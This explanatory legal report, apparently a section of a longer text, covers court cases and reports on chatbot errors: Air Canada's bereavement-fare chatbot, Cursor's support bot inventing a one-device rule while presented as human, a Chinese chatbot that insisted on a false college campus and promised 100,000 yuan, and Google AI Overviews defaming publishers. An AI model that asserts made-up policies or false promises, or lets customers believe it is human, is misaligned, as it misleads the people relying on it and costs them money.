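Most wrong answers from chatbots leave no public record, because a customer who gets the wrong refund form usually tries again or gives up. In the best-documented cases, somebody sued or posted the exchange online. Two of these cases involve customer support chatbots that misinformed customers of the airline Air Canada and the software company behind Cursor. Two others involve a Chinese chatbot and Google's AI Overviews, which answer questions on any topic.

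### Air Canada's refund for past flights

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt went to the airline's website that day to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. It replied that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The airline's policy excluded requests made after the trip, and the chatbot's reply linked to the page that explained this.

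Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the difference.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Under this rule, a company that owes a customer a duty of care must pay if it carelessly gives false information and the customer loses money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website. The airline also pointed to the page with the correct information, but did not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against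 another. It cited the terms of its tariff but did not supply the text.

Moffatt won 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the price paid and the reduced price. Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars. (The award seems to be 20 dollars too low. The tickets cost 794.98 and 845.38 dollars, which makes 1,640.36, but the tribunal used 1,630.36. It also made a ten-dollar mistake when it added up the reduced price of the first flight.)

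The decision does not establish how the chatbot worked, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) presents the case as an AI system filling a gap in its knowledge, but nothing in the decision supports this. The conversation took place a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many companies' chatbots still sent prepared replies. An employee may have written the reply incorrectly or failed to update it. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step beyond earlier law, which dealt with pre-programmed tools, but the step was even smaller if this chatbot was also pre-programmed.

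### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a program that helps developers write code, were logged out when they switched between computers. Those who asked customer support about it got an email from "Sam". eWeek quotes Sam's explanation that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

Cursor had no such rule. Sam was an AI support bot that had invented it, Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*. Users shared the story on Hacker News and Reddit, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on Reddit and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. The company refunded the user and began labelling support replies written by AI, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which summarises a report in The Register.

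Retrieval would probably not have helped the bot, because the company was still looking for the cause of the logouts and its help pages were unlikely to explain them. The bot should have said it did not know or passed the message to an employee. Passing it on might also have alerted the company to the bug sooner. Goldman quotes Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, who criticised Cursor for letting customers think Sam was human. Customers who believed an employee had written to them had less reason to doubt the rule.

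PYMNTS reviewed such failures in July 2026 and named no customer service case more recent than Cursor's. The supermarket assistant Olive made news in February 2026, but not for stating a false policy. The main cases of 2026 involve general services rather than customer service.

### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

On 29 June 2025, a Chinese user named Liang asked a general chatbot about applying to a college. *AI提供不实信息，有没有责任？* (2026) describes it as a vocational college in Yunnan province. The most detailed account of what followed is Song and Wu's (2026) *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (roughly, "China's first lawsuit over a generative AI hallucination"). The chatbot gave inaccurate information about one of the college's campuses. When Liang objected, it repeated that the campus existed and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After Liang showed it admissions information from the college's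 website, the chatbot admitted the mistake and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

The court dismissed his claim, and neither side appealed. Some accounts, including one by the law firm Gowling WLG on Mondaq, date the ruling to January 2026. But CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) cites a court announcement of 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken effect. The full judgment was still not public in February 2026, so these details come from summaries.

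The court first decided that the promise did not bind the company. Under Chinese law, an AI system is not a person and cannot make a promise or act as anyone's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to announce an offer of its own, and had never indicated it would be bound by what the chatbot generated. The court also found that, given ordinary business practice, Liang had no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

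It then considered whether the company was liable for the false information. It classified the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to show that the company was at fault. Had it been a product, the company could have been liable without fault. The court distinguished three duties:

1. The company must strictly check for content that the law prohibits.
2. It must clearly tell users that answers may be wrong, with a specific warning at the right moment when important interests are at stake.
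3. It must use the methods common in its industry to make answers more accurate, but need not guarantee that they are correct.

The court concluded that the company had taken reasonable care, since it had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat window, and had used retrieval. Liang also failed to prove a loss. He said the error had made him miss a chance to apply, but he offered no evidence, and the court found that the false information had not materially affected his decision.

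### Google's answer about two publishers

In January 2026, a Google search for a German publisher's online shop and the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), which Google's search box had suggested, produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes". The overview described the business as known for dubious practices, such as luring customers into paid subscriptions without their knowledge, and linked it and a related publisher to other companies.

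The publishers had no connection with those companies. The overview's first listed source was a law firm's warning that mentioned neither publisher. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, first by letter and email and then, at Google's request, through an online form. A search on 10 February still brought up a similar text, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of these claims or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each violation (LG München I, 2026). The order is an interim injunction, which protects the publishers temporarily and awards no damages. The court rejected part of the application. For example, it did not ban a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collector, because they had not shown it was false.

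German courts normally require a search engine to act only once it knows of an obvious violation, since it only links to other people's pages. The Munich court held that this protection did not cover the overview, because Google's system had summarised and arranged the material in its own words and added claims that none of the linked pages made. The court therefore treated the overview as Google's own statement. It reasoned that the publishers might otherwise have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the false claims.

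Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Google plans to appeal, Tech Times reported in June (*Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). Google also told The Decoder that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That defence fits an overview that repeats a website's false claim better than one that adds a new one.

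### Ordinary wording in all four cases

Slang did not cause any of these errors. Moffatt's exact question is not in the decision, but the chatbot recognised that it was about bereavement fares. Cursor's bot recognised that users were asking about logouts, and the Chinese chatbot recognised that Liang was asking about a college. In the Munich case, the search was a shop's name and an ordinary German word, and Google's system confused companies, not the meanings of words. PYMNTS likewise concludes that the Air Canada and Cursor chatbots did not fail because they misunderstood the question. Both misstated or invented a company policy.

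Lawsuits and news reports probably over-represent invented answers compared with misunderstandings. When a chatbot misunderstands the headphones customer and sends her a refund form, she can see that it is the wrong form and reject it. She has no such way to spot a false policy written in fluent English, so she is more likely to act on it and lose money. The cases in this section therefore do not show that misunderstood slang is harmless or rare.

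### How far the courts differ

The three courts were deciding different questions, so their rulings may not conflict, even though a company lost in Canada and Germany and won in China.

| | Air Canada | Hangzhou | Munich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sued? | A customer | A user | The businesses described |
| What did they want? | Money for a loss | Money for a loss and a broken promise | An end to the false claims |
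| Did they have to show fault? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What did the company know? | Its own fare policy | No special knowledge of the college | The content of the linked pages |
| Result | Damages | Claim dismissed | Interim injunction |

The Canadian tribunal and the Hangzhou court both asked whether the company had taken reasonable care. Air Canada had written its own fare policy and could have checked the chatbot's answer against it. The Chinese company would have had to check facts about every college in the country and about anything else users might ask. Moffatt also proved a loss, while Liang did not.

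The Munich court did not consider fault because the publishers wanted an order to stop the claims. Damages under German law would normally require intent or negligence. The court also said that a duty to check an overview might arise only after somebody complains, but it did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained. So the ruling does not make Google pay for every mistake in an overview.

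An electronics shop that uses a chatbot to answer its customers is in much the same position as Air Canada, even if the model belongs to another company. The shop can check answers about its guarantee against its own documents, and customers will reasonably assume that the answers come from the shop. The Hangzhou court's point about promises may also apply less strongly to the shop, because shops regularly offer refunds through customer service, while users have little reason to think that a general chatbot can give away its developer's money.

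Courts elsewhere need not follow the Canadian tribunal, but Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says an English court would probably reason similarly. It says the law is unsettled on how much oversight is reasonable and on who is responsible when an outside supplier provides the AI system. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, lawyers in South Africa, think the company that deploys a chatbot would probably be liable there, though no reported case has tested this.

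### The arguments about liability

The main argument for holding a company to its chatbot's answers is that the company chose to deploy the chatbot and can control it. The company decides which documents the chatbot reads, which subjects it covers and when an employee takes over, while the customer usually sees only the answer.

Liability also affects how often a chatbot should guess. In the earlier example, a wrong answer cost the shop 20 euros and a hand-over cost 4, which put the threshold for answering at 80%. If the law leaves the customer to bear 15 of those 20 euros, the shop's own cost falls to 5 euros and the threshold drops to 1 − 4/5, or 20%. A wrong answer still costs 20 euros in total, but the shop now saves money by letting its chatbot guess.

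If companies were bound by everything their chatbots said, people would try to extract promises from them. Users can push a chatbot into saying things, and the offer of 100,000 yuan came up in an argument with Liang. The Canadian ruling avoids this problem because it did not make the chatbot's reply part of a contract. Moffatt had to show that relying on the reply was reasonable and led to a loss. Someone who had talked a chatbot into an absurd refund would struggle to show that.

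The Hangzhou court required fault because developers of general chatbots cannot foresee or control each answer well enough, there is no practical quality standard for answers on every subject, and false information is not usually highly dangerous in itself. It added that stricter liability might hold back the industry. In comments published with Song and Wu's report, a judge of the court warned of a "chilling effect" on innovation and argued that a duty of care can develop along with the technology.

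Under this approach, Liang could show that the answer was wrong, but an outsider can hardly tell whether a company's safeguards meet the industry standard. The standard could also be too low. If every developer's chatbot often makes up college campuses, a user might have no claim against any of them. CTILS reports that the Hangzhou court expects stricter safeguards from services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling, which reduces this problem for the most serious subjects.

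A duty of reasonable care suits general chatbots better than a shop's chatbot. The shop answers questions on few subjects, has the correct policy on file and can pass other questions to an employee. If its chatbot misstates a guarantee, the shop will struggle to argue that it could not have prevented the mistake.

### What a warning achieves

Warning users that answers may be wrong has different effects under these approaches. In the Hangzhou case, the company's duties included giving this warning, and doing so helped it win. But the warning did not replace its other duties, and the court also considered what the company had done to improve accuracy.

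The Air Canada decision does not mention any general warning telling customers to check the chatbot's answers. The closest thing to one was a link to the correct policy, which did not protect the airline because the tribunal held that customers should not have to compare two parts of one website. The tribunal would probably have objected to a general warning for the same reason.

In the Munich case, Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI-generated information and can check the links. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) reports that Google also relied on its notice that "AI can make mistakes". The court replied that people are responsible for a false statement even if readers could discover that it is false, and that overviews would be far less useful if users had to check every link. But it found that these overviews contained no sign that their content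 might be unreliable, so a prominent warning inside the text might still make some difference.

A warning to users helps the people an answer is about even less. The publishers could still have lost customers who had not read Google's notice carefully, whether or not they had read it themselves.

According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a warning is one of several facts used in the United States to decide whether a customer's reliance on a chatbot was reasonable. The warning may count for little if the chatbot is inside the customer's account, addresses her by name and states a payment deadline without expressing doubt. A general warning also appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help her identify which ones to check. By contrast, if a shop's chatbot writes "I found no rule about refurbished headphones", she knows what to ask an employee.

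### What regulators require

Financial regulators have begun to expect firms to manage invented answers. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, addressed them in its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report. According to PYMNTS, the report identifies a risk but does not set a maximum error rate, and FINRA also warns firms to develop procedures for AI agents that may go beyond what the user intended.

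Chinese rules go further by requiring providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy. CTILS notes that providers must make an effort but need not be right every time. For Britain, Legal 500 cites the Online Safety Act, which may cover some chatbots, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which could extend that act to more AI services. Those laws mainly address harmful content and would do little to help a customer who got a wrong answer about a refund.

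Older rules can apply even when a chatbot says nothing false. The US analysis on Mondaq gives the example of a bank customer who writes "That transfer was not mine". Under the US rule Regulation E, a bank must start a set procedure once it receives valid notice of an error in an electronic transfer. The notice can be oral or written, but must identify the customer and the account and explain why she thinks there is an error. Regulation Z, which covers billing errors on credit accounts, generally requires written notice to a designated address within 60 days of the creditor sending the first statement with the error.

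Whether a message to a chatbot counts as notice depends on the rule, the message and the bank's own procedures. If it does count and the chatbot only sends a polite reply, the bank may fail to meet a legal duty. The chatbot might also misread slang, as when a customer writes "that transfer wasn't me, I got finessed", meaning that somebody cheated her. If the chatbot files this as general feedback, the bank may never investigate the transfer.

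The same analysis cites a 2023 paper on chatbots in consumer finance by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. The bureau listed inaccurate answers, failure to recognise disputes and poor access to timely human help as recurring problems. It also said that the paper imposed no obligations and defined no rights, so a customer cannot rely on it to demand help from a human employee.
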